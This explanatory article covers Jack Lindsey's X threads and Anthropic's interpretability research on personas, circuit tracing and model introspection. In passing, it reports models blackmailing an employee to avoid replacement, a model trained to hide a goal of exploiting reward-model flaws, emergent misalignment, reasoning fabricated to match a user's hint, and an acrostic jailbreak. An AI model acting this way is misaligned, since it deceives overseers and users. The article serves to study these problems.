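# Jack Lindsey's X account and its explanations of interpretability and model introspection at Anthropic

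## Who Jack Lindsey is and what "model psychiatry" means

Jack Lindsey is a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. He works in interpretability, the study of what computations happen inside a model and how they produce its behaviour. He leads a team that studies topics more familiar from psychology, such as personality, emotion and self-knowledge. He posts on X as @Jack_W_Lindsey, under the description "Neuroscience of AI brains". When a paper comes out, he posts a thread that announces it and explains the main findings.

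Lindsey earned his PhD at Columbia University's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, according to *Jack Lindsey*, a profile page on the site of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. In *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), an interview with his father Brink Lindsey for the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, he described his doctoral work as building computational models of recorded brain activity. He was especially interested in the rules by which connections between neurons change as an animal learns. Threads on his X account from 2020 and 2022 discuss learning and memory in brains.

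He joined Anthropic about two years before that April 2026 interview, in part because "real neuroscience is just way too hard". An experimenter can record only some of an animal's neurons, for a limited time, and has to coax the animal into doing the task. With a language model, a researcher can record everything, on any task, as often as they like. Lindsey acknowledged that researchers' understanding of the models has not yet caught up with this complete access.

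### Layers, activations, features and steering

A language model takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model computes the probabilities through a stack of layers. It holds a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer transforms these lists and passes them to the next. The lists are the model's activations, and Lindsey is referring to them when he talks about neurons "lighting up".

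Researchers learn almost nothing by reading the numbers one at a time. VentureBeat explained in 2024, when covering an earlier Anthropic study, that each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are patterns across the whole list that appear when the text concerns, say, Texas or deception. Such a direction, or a unit that a second network has learned to pick out, is called a feature. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet for general readers, gives "friendship" and "screwdrivers" as examples of concepts that one such method uncovers. Nobody has found a single neuron for guilt, so when Lindsey speaks of "guilt or shame neurons" in the interview, he is using shorthand for a feature.

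Steering turns a feature up or down. If h is the list of activations at some layer and v is the direction for a concept, steering replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α subtracts the concept. In its best-known demonstration, Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept bringing up the bridge.

Steering matters because a feature that is active whenever a model cheats might play no part in causing the cheating. If the cheating rises and falls as researchers steer the feature, the feature plays some part in causing it. Very strong steering is less informative, since it pushes activations to values they would not reach in ordinary use.

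### From "AI psychiatry" to "model psych"

The general press first reported the team's name in August 2025, when Hayden Field wrote in The Verge article *Anthropic studied what gives an AI system its ‘personality’* that Anthropic had picked Lindsey to lead a "fledgling" team for "AI psychiatry" and was hiring for it. The medical term fits the problem Lindsey described to Field, which is that models can "slip into different modes" and become sycophantic or malicious, sometimes during a conversation and sometimes as a side effect of training.

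"AI psychiatry" later became "model psychiatry" and then "model psych". Lindsey's MATS profile uses "Model Psych", and he joked in the Niskanen interview that the second word "stands for psychology or psychiatry or psychic" and that nobody really knows which.

Lindsey told his father that if interpretability as a whole is like neuroscience, the psych team does something like cognitive neuroscience, on the border with psychology. A colleague elsewhere in interpretability might study how a model adds two numbers, while the psych team studies "higher order forms of cognition", including personality traits, emotional reactions, introspection and a model's grasp of its situation. The team uses the same tools to audit Claude models, checking their activations for signs of deception or awareness of being tested.

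Artificial neurons only loosely resemble biological ones, so the comparison with brains may be limited. When asked how studying animal brains had qualified him to study language models, Lindsey began his answer with "I'm not sure it does".

### Three studies of personas

Personas have been the team's most visible subject. To make a chatbot, developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which they call pre-training. In post-training, they train it further on conversations between a user and an "Assistant", written like a script. The user's messages are the human's lines, and the model writes the Assistant's. A persona is a character the model plays in this way, and Claude is the name of Anthropic's Assistant. Lindsey said that if the script has John F. Kennedy or Joan of Arc instead, the model will play them as well as it can, though probably less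 well than it plays the Assistant.

Three of Lindsey's posts on X present research on these characters. The August 2025 post is about persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) cites public changes in chatbots' character as the motive for the research, such as when Microsoft's Bing declared love for users and threatened them with blackmail. The method needs only a description of a trait, such as "evil". According to VentureBeat, an automated pipeline writes opposed instructions ("You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI") and a set of questions, which the model answers under both instructions. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two conditions. The researchers tried this on two open models, whose weights anyone can download.

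Training a model on flawed data, even wrong answers to maths questions, can shift it towards the evil direction. Subtracting the evil vector after training corrected this but, as InfoQ (2025) reported, made the model less intelligent. The alternative, which Lindsey likened to a vaccine, was to add the vector during training and stop adding it once the model went into use. Training changes a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer does, to fit the data better. If the vector already produces the evil behaviour that fits the data, there is less pressure on the weights to change in that direction, and removing the vector leaves a model that never learned the trait.

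Field's article muddled this step. It says the researchers "deleted the learned 'personality'" at deployment, but it also quotes Lindsey's explanation that the model "doesn't have to learn" it.

Persona vectors isolate one trait at a time, while the research behind Lindsey's January 2026 post maps whole characters. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gave the paper's title as *The Assistant Axis* and its date as 15 January. According to Anthropic, the researchers had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters and recorded the activations for each. In all three models, the direction along which the characters differed most ran from evaluators, consultants and analysts at one end to ghosts, hermits and leviathans at the other. The Assistant was at the same end as the consultants. The researchers found a very similar axis in the models before post-training,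 so the Assistant seems to inherit something from the helpful professionals in the pre-training text.

The researchers also used the axis as a safety measure. They found the range that activations normally occupy along it and, whenever activations left that range, moved them back to its edge. This "activation capping" cut harmful responses by roughly half on a set of 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety training, with no loss on tests of ability.

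Models also drifted without any attack. In thousands of simulated conversations, coding kept them near the Assistant persona, while therapy-like talk and questions about the model's own nature drew them away. In one, Llama slid into the role of a distressed user's romantic companion and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts, which capping prevented. Lindsey told his father that drift "comes up a lot" in long conversations, especially personal ones. He may well be right, but the evidence comes from simulated users and models other than Claude, and it doesn't measure how often drift happens in real conversations.

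The February 2026 post concerns a theory that Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) proposed in *The Persona Selection Model*. In this theory, pre-training gives a model a large cast of characters, and post-training mostly selects and refines one of them. They did not claim the idea was original. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) had already recommended describing chatbots in terms of role-play, so that people could use everyday psychological words without crediting the models with human characteristics they lack.

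What the 2026 version adds is a rule for predicting what training will do. Suppose developers train a model to give answer y to prompt x. The rule is to ask what sort of character would say y in reply to x, and to expect the Assistant to become more like that character. Marks and colleagues compared the process to Bayesian updating, which one can write as

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

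In words, a character gains weight if it was likely to give that answer, and it starts from however plausible it was beforehand.

Their main example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. Models trained to write code with security holes began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, though nothing in the training data mentioned either. According to the persona account, someone who slips holes into a customer's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. The account also explains why openly asking for insecure code in the training prompts prevents this. The model is then following instructions when it writes the code, so training on the same code no longer makes it broadly malicious.

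Lindsey's description for a general audience overstates the finding. He said in the interview that such a model "just goes into this complete evil mode", but the training only makes malicious answers more common, and most answers remain unremarkable.

A fair complaint about this kind of evidence is that the theory came after the results. If the training had produced a merely sloppy assistant, the formula could have explained that too, since far more insecure code comes from careless programmers than from saboteurs. The training data weakens this complaint somewhat, because many of the examples insert a glaring security hole that nobody asked for, which is not a mistake beginners usually make. An alternative explanation is harder to find for another case, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names went on to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth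 century. Still, a prediction recorded before the experiment would be stronger evidence than any of these.

### Anthropomorphising the character but not the machine

Lindsey's view that the language model is not human-like, but the characters it plays are, follows from the same distinction. The published wording is more cautious about the model. Marks and colleagues called it "fraught" to attribute beliefs, goals or values to the model itself, and "sensible" to attribute them to a character in a story the model generates. Anthropic's summary for the public leaves open whether the underlying system is human-like "in its own right".

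A language model first learns to predict what people write, which requires some understanding of their feelings and motives. Anthropic gives an example in its account of research on emotion concepts: an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. When the model later has to play an assistant, it has little besides this knowledge of human psychology to build the character from.

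The activations fit that picture. Marks and colleagues cited work on OpenAI's GPT-4o in which one feature largely controlled emergent misalignment and was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Claude's behaviour fits the picture too, in ways no developer trained for. Claude wrote of "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model in charge of a vending business told a customer that it would deliver in person, in a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

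Models also make mistakes that no person would, such as answering that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the underlying model, which lacks the ability to simulate the competent character it is meant to produce. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because human-like behaviour is attributed to the character and strange behaviour to the underlying model.

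Some critics reject the human half of the position. Field wrote that AI "doesn't actually have a personality or character traits" and is a large-scale pattern matcher. The philosopher Jonathan Birch makes a more developed argument. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) summarised his view as being that the characters are projections in the user's mind and have no mental states. Birch argues this partly on the grounds that several models may help simulate one character.

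Neither objection does much to weaken the claim by Lindsey and his co-authors that reasoning about the Assistant's psychology predicts what the system will do. Such predictions can succeed whether or not the Assistant is conscious. Lindsey and his co-authors took a similar approach to consciousness, recommending that developers generally treat the Assistant as if it had moral status whether or not it "really" does.

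A result from their own paper is harder to reconcile with the distinction between character and machine. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user says a coin toss will decide its task. Heads meant an easy probability question, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the outcome, so the model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the post-trained model leaned towards whichever outcome led to the task Claude prefers, while the version from before post-training stayed near even odds. If Claude's preferences belonged only to the Assistant character, they should not have affected how the model completed the user's message.

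Marks and colleagues offered several readings. The Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, so that the character is still the source. Or the model itself may have acquired preferences, a possibility that worries people who picture the Assistant as a mask on an alien creature. As evidence against the second reading, they noted that post-trained models mostly behave like plain text predictors outside a chat. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given only a request for a poem about cats, with no chat around it, it treated the request as part of a programming file and completed the file.

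Lindsey's own explanations do not always keep to this distinction either. In one Anthropic test, older models acting as an email assistant discovered that an employee was about to replace them and was having an affair, and they blackmailed the employee. In the interview, Lindsey explained this by describing the model as an author with two impulses, to stay true to Claude and to tell a good story, and said that the story sometimes wins. The comparison is helpful, but it attributes impulses to the machine. If it is right, knowing Claude's character thoroughly would not be enough to predict what the system does.

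The paper leaves that question open, though its authors expect that much heavier post-training will create more opportunities for goals that belong to no persona. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they had not found the theory a weaker guide, but they based this on intuition rather than measurement.

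## Explaining circuit tracing and attribution graphs, March to July 2025

The persona studies look for directions that correspond to traits and characters. Before them, Lindsey worked on the more ambitious project of following a model's computation step by step from the prompt to the next word of the answer. He announced it on X on 27 March 2025, in a thread where he asked whether a model's computations form a coherent "thought process" and offered five takeaways.

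Anthropic published two papers that day. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model.

### From a prompt to a graph

Language models like Claude have attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which use neurons to process each token's activations separately. Since most neurons respond to several unrelated things, the researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers using features instead of neurons.

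Each feature reads the activations at one layer and stays at zero unless its input passes a threshold. Once active, it can add to the MLP output at that layer and at every later layer. If a(k) is the list of feature activations at layer k, the transcoder's imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where each W is a table of learned weights. Training shrinks the squared difference between this imitation and the real output, and it penalises the transcoder for using many features at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.

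Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter paths because their features can write to later layers. Models often strengthen the same signal layer after layer. When Ameisen and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each layer, one prompt about capital cities produced a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features at the first layer.

The researchers then run the real model on a chosen prompt. They record which earlier tokens each attention head (a unit of an attention layer) read from and how much the model rescaled its activations, a step called normalisation, and hold both fixed. They also add an error term at each layer and token to correct whatever the transcoder got wrong there. The substitute then reproduces the real model's activations and output on that prompt exactly. Because the error terms guarantee this match, it is not evidence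 that the transcoder works the way the model does.

Fixing attention and normalisation also makes the direct influence of one feature on another simple to calculate:

influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight stays constant for that prompt, and the influences on a feature add up to its total input. An attribution graph shows the features, input tokens, error terms and candidate outputs as points, and the influences as lines between them.

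Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines. A pruning program removes the points that contribute little to the output. This typically cuts the number of points by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of points can still remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand. The papers' diagrams, with a few labelled boxes, come from this grouping and so depend on the researchers' judgement.

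The introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have combined two facts or memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "Texas" has an activation of 4.0 and a weight of 0.5 to "say Austin", while "say a capital" has an activation of 3.0 and a weight of 0.4. Multiplying activation by weight gives influences of 2.0 and 1.2, so "say Austin" receives a total of 3.2. Without "Texas", it would receive only 1.2, and if its threshold were 2.0, it would switch off.

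So far this is a prediction about the substitute model. To test it, the researchers steer the same features in the real model, usually by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which is a stronger change than removing them. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

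The swap is the most convincing part of the experiment. Almost any damage to a model might stop it from outputting "Austin", but random damage would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers had inserted. The graph also contained direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

### Rhymes, sums and a convenient cosine

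Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise a rhyme when it reached the end of the line, since it writes one token at a time.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line that led naturally to "habit" instead. The researchers also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the new line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time. Steering worked only at the line break. The planned word also affected earlier words. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which set up the comparison with a rabbit.

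This is good evidence that Haiku can choose a rhyme ahead of time and write towards it. It is less clear how often Haiku does this, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the transcoder may have missed these features, or the model may not have planned its rhymes.

In another case, the model worked backwards from a suggested answer. The researchers asked Haiku for a calculation that included multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku cannot compute that cosine directly. It wrote out steps that looked like a calculation and gave the cosine as roughly 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. (The true value, in radians, is about 0.76.) The graph showed that the 0.8 came from the hint, and when the researchers changed the hint, Haiku changed its written reasoning to reach the new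 answer. In an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, Haiku did the calculation properly and reached the right answer whatever the hint.

Nobody could have learned this from the written reasoning, because it looked much the same in both cases. Lindsey and colleagues could see with their method that the model had used the hint, but not why the model had attended to it.

Haiku's explanation of how it adds numbers also differed from its actual computation, though less seriously. To add 36 and 59, Haiku ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other used something like a memorised table to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the standard school method of carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating human explanations,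 and learn to do arithmetic separately.

In another case relevant to the persona theory, Anthropic researchers had trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature representing those flaws was active in all 100 short chats they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 messages without the chat format. Training seems to have attached the hidden goal to the Assistant character. Suppressing this feature and related ones cut the chance that the model would add an unrequested rhyme about a poem it had just written, one of its flaw-exploiting habits, from about 48% to 12%.

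On X, Lindsey used the words "thoughtful" and "alarmingly clever". The rhyme and cosine examples make those words understandable, but "thoughtful" is a poor description of another case in the same paper. A user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a phrase and asked how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word letter by letter, through separate paths that never combined into the idea of a bomb, and began to comply. It refused only when it started a new sentence.

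Lindsey and colleagues were more modest in the March 2025 paper, where they estimated that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They called their examples "existence proofs", meaning that each mechanism operates in at least one context, and "undoubtedly a biased sample". A reader who saw only the successes could easily conclude, wrongly, that researchers could now read a model's reasoning on demand.

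### Why the model looks where it looks

Holding attention fixed was one cause of the failures. It keeps the arithmetic simple, but the resulting graph can show what information moved between two tokens without showing why the model moved it. Lindsey's thread of 31 July 2025 presented a partial remedy, which *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes in full.

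When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph showed only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", which is easy to guess. It left out the more interesting part, why the model attended to that word and not another.

An attention head decides this by giving each earlier token a score. Let x be the activations at the current token (the "query") and y the activations at an earlier one (the "key"). The score is

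score = xᵀ M y

where M is a table of weights belonging to that head. Researchers can write x and y as sums of features, each with an activation and a direction. Multiplying out the brackets then turns the score into a sum with one term for each pair of features:

score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ M vⱼ) + leftover terms

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the current token, and bⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at the earlier token. The pairwise terms are called QK attributions, from "query" and "key". A large positive term means that the pair of features increased the head's attention to the earlier token, and a negative term means that the pair reduced it. The leftover terms cover a constant bias and whatever the features don't capture.

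In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads combined two rules, one for attending to names and one for attending to the names of aunts or uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only where those heads used them to compute attention scores, and the model offered generic aunts' names instead. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They suspect that other heads compensate when one stops attending, because they needed fewer than half as many when they froze the rest. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues had already described, in an interim note before the July paper, how hard it is to study attention when its features are spread across heads.

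The method also confirmed an earlier guess about multiple-choice questions. Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. A "correct answer" feature activated on 1945, and certain attention heads attended to the option with that feature. The researchers could change the model's choice by moving the feature to a wrong option. They could not fully trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured that part of the graph.

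Kamath and colleagues got their most surprising result by asking Haiku whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted, and others did so when it clashed. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the inputs to these heads flipped the answer from yes to no. The researchers found no clear evidence that Haiku recalled the colour of bananas and compared it with the colour in the question. The same heads seemed to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23, apparently without Haiku first working out the sum.

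The extension also has limitations. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues replaced the cross-layer transcoder with sparse autoencoders at every layer. This limits each link to a single attention layer, but influences through the MLP layers are no longer strictly proportional, so sums like those in the Dallas example become local approximations. Attention also depends on how tokens score relative to each other, and a high score has little effect if another token scores higher. The method breaks down each score, but researchers still have to search by hand for the reasons other tokens scored lower.

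Anthropic was still using QK attributions in 2026. An article that year on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's site for interpretability research, applied them to attention heads that match words loosely, such as "aunt" with "uncle", or a word with its translation.

### Doubts about the substitute

The most basic worry is that the graphs describe the transcoder rather than the model. Without error terms, the best transcoder for a small 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the model only half the time, on prompts from which Ameisen and colleagues had removed the easiest predictions. For Haiku, the transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 22%. Error terms sometimes dominate a graph. When a user used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, nearly every point in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term, and the researchers could not trace why the model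 refused.

Even a substitute that imitated the real model's outputs better could produce them in a different way. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). The differences compounded over later layers, especially in the sizes of the effects, so short links in a graph are more reliable than long chains.

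The steering checks help, but they are coarse. The researchers usually steered whole groups of features and reported the range of layers where the effect was largest. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that some checks on intermediate features were bound to succeed because of how the intervention works, and they regarded changes in the model's output as the best evidence. The state capitals and rhyming examples are well supported by that standard.

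Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried the method on a problem with a partly known answer. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied model, and prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where any later year is a sensible answer. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had found neurons in this model that suppress years before the starting date and promote years after it.

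Goodfire's transcoder found relevant features, several of which became active just before larger numbers in ordinary text. Another, unexpected feature promoted even numbers after odd ones and was active in phrases like "pros and cons". But the overall picture was messier than the earlier one. The feature with the most influence on one likely answer promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 for a war that began in 1790. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 11. A third, fairly influential, promoted small numbers, although the task calls for larger ones.

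Goodfire could not explain why some features' effects on the output didn't match the texts that activated them. The mismatch may come partly from the test, which selected features from a single prompt and measured each in isolation. Even so, the result is a reason for caution when there is no earlier analysis to compare with, as is the case for nearly everything in the Haiku paper.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Goodfire, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and Decode also published a joint set of replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring models' features. The group included Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In December 2025, however, that team moved away from full reverse-engineering as its goal. It did so because of its view of which research is worth the effort, and the decision does not show that any particular graph is wrong.

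Lindsey and his Anthropic colleagues had conceded some of this in advance. They called their method a "stepping stone" and doubted that cross-layer transcoders were the best long-term tool. They also warned that finding nothing alarming in a model should be only slightly reassuring, since the method could easily miss a problem.

They defended the method by saying that it suggests explanations nobody had thought of. A simpler tool can test whether a model plans its rhymes, but only after someone has thought of that possibility. They said that a trained person can spot the key mechanism in a good graph within ten minutes. The rhyming result supports their defence, since they had expected the model to improvise. But they had not formally recorded their predictions, so it is hard to check their impression that the graphs often surprised them.

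Cammarata, at Goodfire, raised a more radical objection in 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers never needed a second network, because a model's own neurons are mostly understandable. The case for transcoders assumes that models have more concepts than neurons and so pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata helped find the early evidence for this, but now thinks he and others misread it. He says a neuron that seems to do unrelated jobs usually started with one job and expanded from there. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

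In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. His own 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure, a difference he attributes to better tools and newer models.

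Ameisen and colleagues had compared transcoder features with neurons in March 2025, and the features did better on every measure they used. However, they tested older models, and some of their measures were automated scores of how understandable each unit was, the kind of tool Cammarata distrusts. They also noted that attribution graphs can use neurons instead of transcoder features, with the other steps unchanged, so circuit tracing could continue without transcoders if Cammarata is right. A fair test would build both kinds of graph for the same recent model and compare how well each predicts the effects of steering.

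## The introspection study of October 2025 and the tests that followed

When Claude Haiku explained how it had added two numbers, it imitated human explanations instead of describing its own calculation. The same could be true of anything a model writes about its inner life. Its training text is full of people describing their thoughts, so it can write a convincing description whether or not anything inside it matches. Scientific American's *Can a Chatbot be Conscious?* quotes Claude 4 as replying, when asked about its own consciousness, that "there's something happening that feels meaningful to me", but nobody can tell from those words alone whether they describe anything inside it.

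Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to get around this by putting a known concept into a model's activations and checking whether the model's report changed. The idea came partly from the version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* describes a user asking that model for an apple pie recipe without the bridge. The model included the bridge anyway, then wrote "Whoops, let me start over". The model had noticed something odd in its output, and Lindsey wondered whether a model could also detect the odd internal state that caused it.

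### Criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria. One is accuracy, which excludes claims to knowledge the model lacks. Another is grounding, meaning that a different internal state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but its statement isn't grounded, because it learned this in training and would write it without inspecting its internal state.

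Lindsey also requires internality, meaning that the state must influence the description inside the model rather than through text the model has already written. A model that concludes from its own strange replies that someone has jailbroken it does not meet this requirement, because any outside reader could have concluded the same.

Metacognitive representation is the hardest criterion to test. If a researcher pushes a model towards saying "love" and asks what it is thinking about, the model may begin with "I am thinking about" and then say "love". That answer is accurate and grounded, but the model registered nothing about its own state before producing the word. Lindsey wants the report to come from an internal representation of the state, something like "a thought about love". He did not find such representations directly. Instead, he asked models whether they noticed an unexpected thought,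 because being pushed towards a word does not by itself lead a model to answer a yes-or-no question correctly.

### Injecting a concept

To obtain the pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, just before it began to reply. He did the same for 100 other words and subtracted their average:

v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

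The subtraction removes whatever the requests have in common. He then steered the model by adding αv to its activations at the same layer, trying strengths (α) of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

In the prompt, the model was told that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. It was then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued throughout the reply. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. To succeed, a model had to answer coherently, say that it detected an injected thought, and name the right concept, without mentioning that concept before it reported the detection.

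The order matters because steering makes a model likely to write about the concept anyway. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and then changed its answer. By that point it could have inferred the injection from its own text. When a model reports an injection before writing any related word, it can't have inferred this from its text, so the information must have come from its activations.

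Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and the production Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. The best layer in Opus 4.1 was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of layer and strength, so 20% is about ten successes. Choosing the best combination slightly inflates the 20% figure.

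The model failed in several ways. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting a thought in one reply and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". At high injection strengths, the concept dominated its reply, as when an injection of "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

Lindsey checked whether injection makes models more likely to answer yes to any question. He injected the same concepts while asking 20 questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in yes answers. A model might also claim a detection as a way to bring up the concept. To test this, he told Opus 4.1 that it could discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

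Other results were weaker. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. He also tried injecting the negative of each concept's pattern. At a suitable strength, Opus 4.1 detected these about as well, but the words it named ("mirror", "Pennsylvania") followed no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspected it was making up the words, though the detection might still be real.

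### Text, prefilled words and thinking on request

Injecting a concept might also make a model hallucinate the matching word in its input. To check, Lindsey showed models ordinary sentences, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and injected an unrelated concept while they processed the sentence. In some runs he asked the model what word it was thinking about, and in others he asked it to copy the sentence exactly. A grader matched the model's answer to the first question against a list of ten words, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

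Every model got both answers right well above chance across 50 pairs of sentences and concepts, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The models could therefore distinguish the injected concept from the text. But a model could pass the word test just by saying the word that steering favours, and the Opus models did much worse when they were not told to "answer immediately". Lindsey called the result "not particularly surprising".

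His experiment with prefilled answers is more interesting because it doesn't ask the model to look for an injection. Users can write part of the Assistant's reply themselves, a common jailbreaking tactic. Lindsey made the model's answer a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually called it an accident. When he injected "bread" into the activations from before the answer, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intended, and invented a reason for choosing it.

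Injecting the matching concept reduced these denials more than injecting an unrelated one, and injecting it after the prefilled word had no similar effect. Opus 4.1 therefore seems to consult its earlier activations when it judges whether it meant a word. Lindsey describes these as prior "intentions", but the injection may simply have made the sentence seem related to bread. A model that worked out a likely answer afresh would then accept "bread" too. Lindsey acknowledges a spectrum between these possibilities. The effect peaked slightly over halfway through the model, earlier than the best layer for detecting injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

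Finally, Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something, such as aquariums, or while not thinking about it. He measured how closely their activations matched the aquarium pattern as they wrote. Every model showed a stronger match when told to think about the word than when told not to. Most models stayed above the baseline even when told not to think about it. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction.

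In Opus 4.1, the pattern faded to the baseline by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on the text. In the older Claude 3 models, it persisted through the final layer. Lindsey concluded that some models can "silently" regulate their internal states, though very imperfectly. He also said this might not require introspective awareness at all, and less capable models often showed a larger difference between the two instructions.

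### Introspection or anomaly detection?

Nobody outside Anthropic can inject concepts into Claude, so other researchers used open models. In small ones, a bias towards answering "yes" may explain all of the apparent introspection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injection raised the odds of a "yes" as much for control questions as for questions about injected thoughts, though it leaves open whether the same is true of a model as large as Opus 4.

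Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, on 821 concepts. Neither model gave a false alarm, Qwen in 30 control trials and Llama in 50. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable answers and Llama in 31.7%. They named the right concept far less often, Qwen at most 13.9% of the time and Llama at most 12.9%. These lower figures are the ones to compare with Claude's 20%, because Lindsey required the model to both detect the injection and name the right concept.

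Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times in the study, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". If the model had a vague sense of the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have resembled it. "Apple" was also one of the most common answers when a version of Claude Opus 4, trained to avoid refusals, falsely claimed to detect a thought. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 account of human introspection, in which people invent explanations after the fact.

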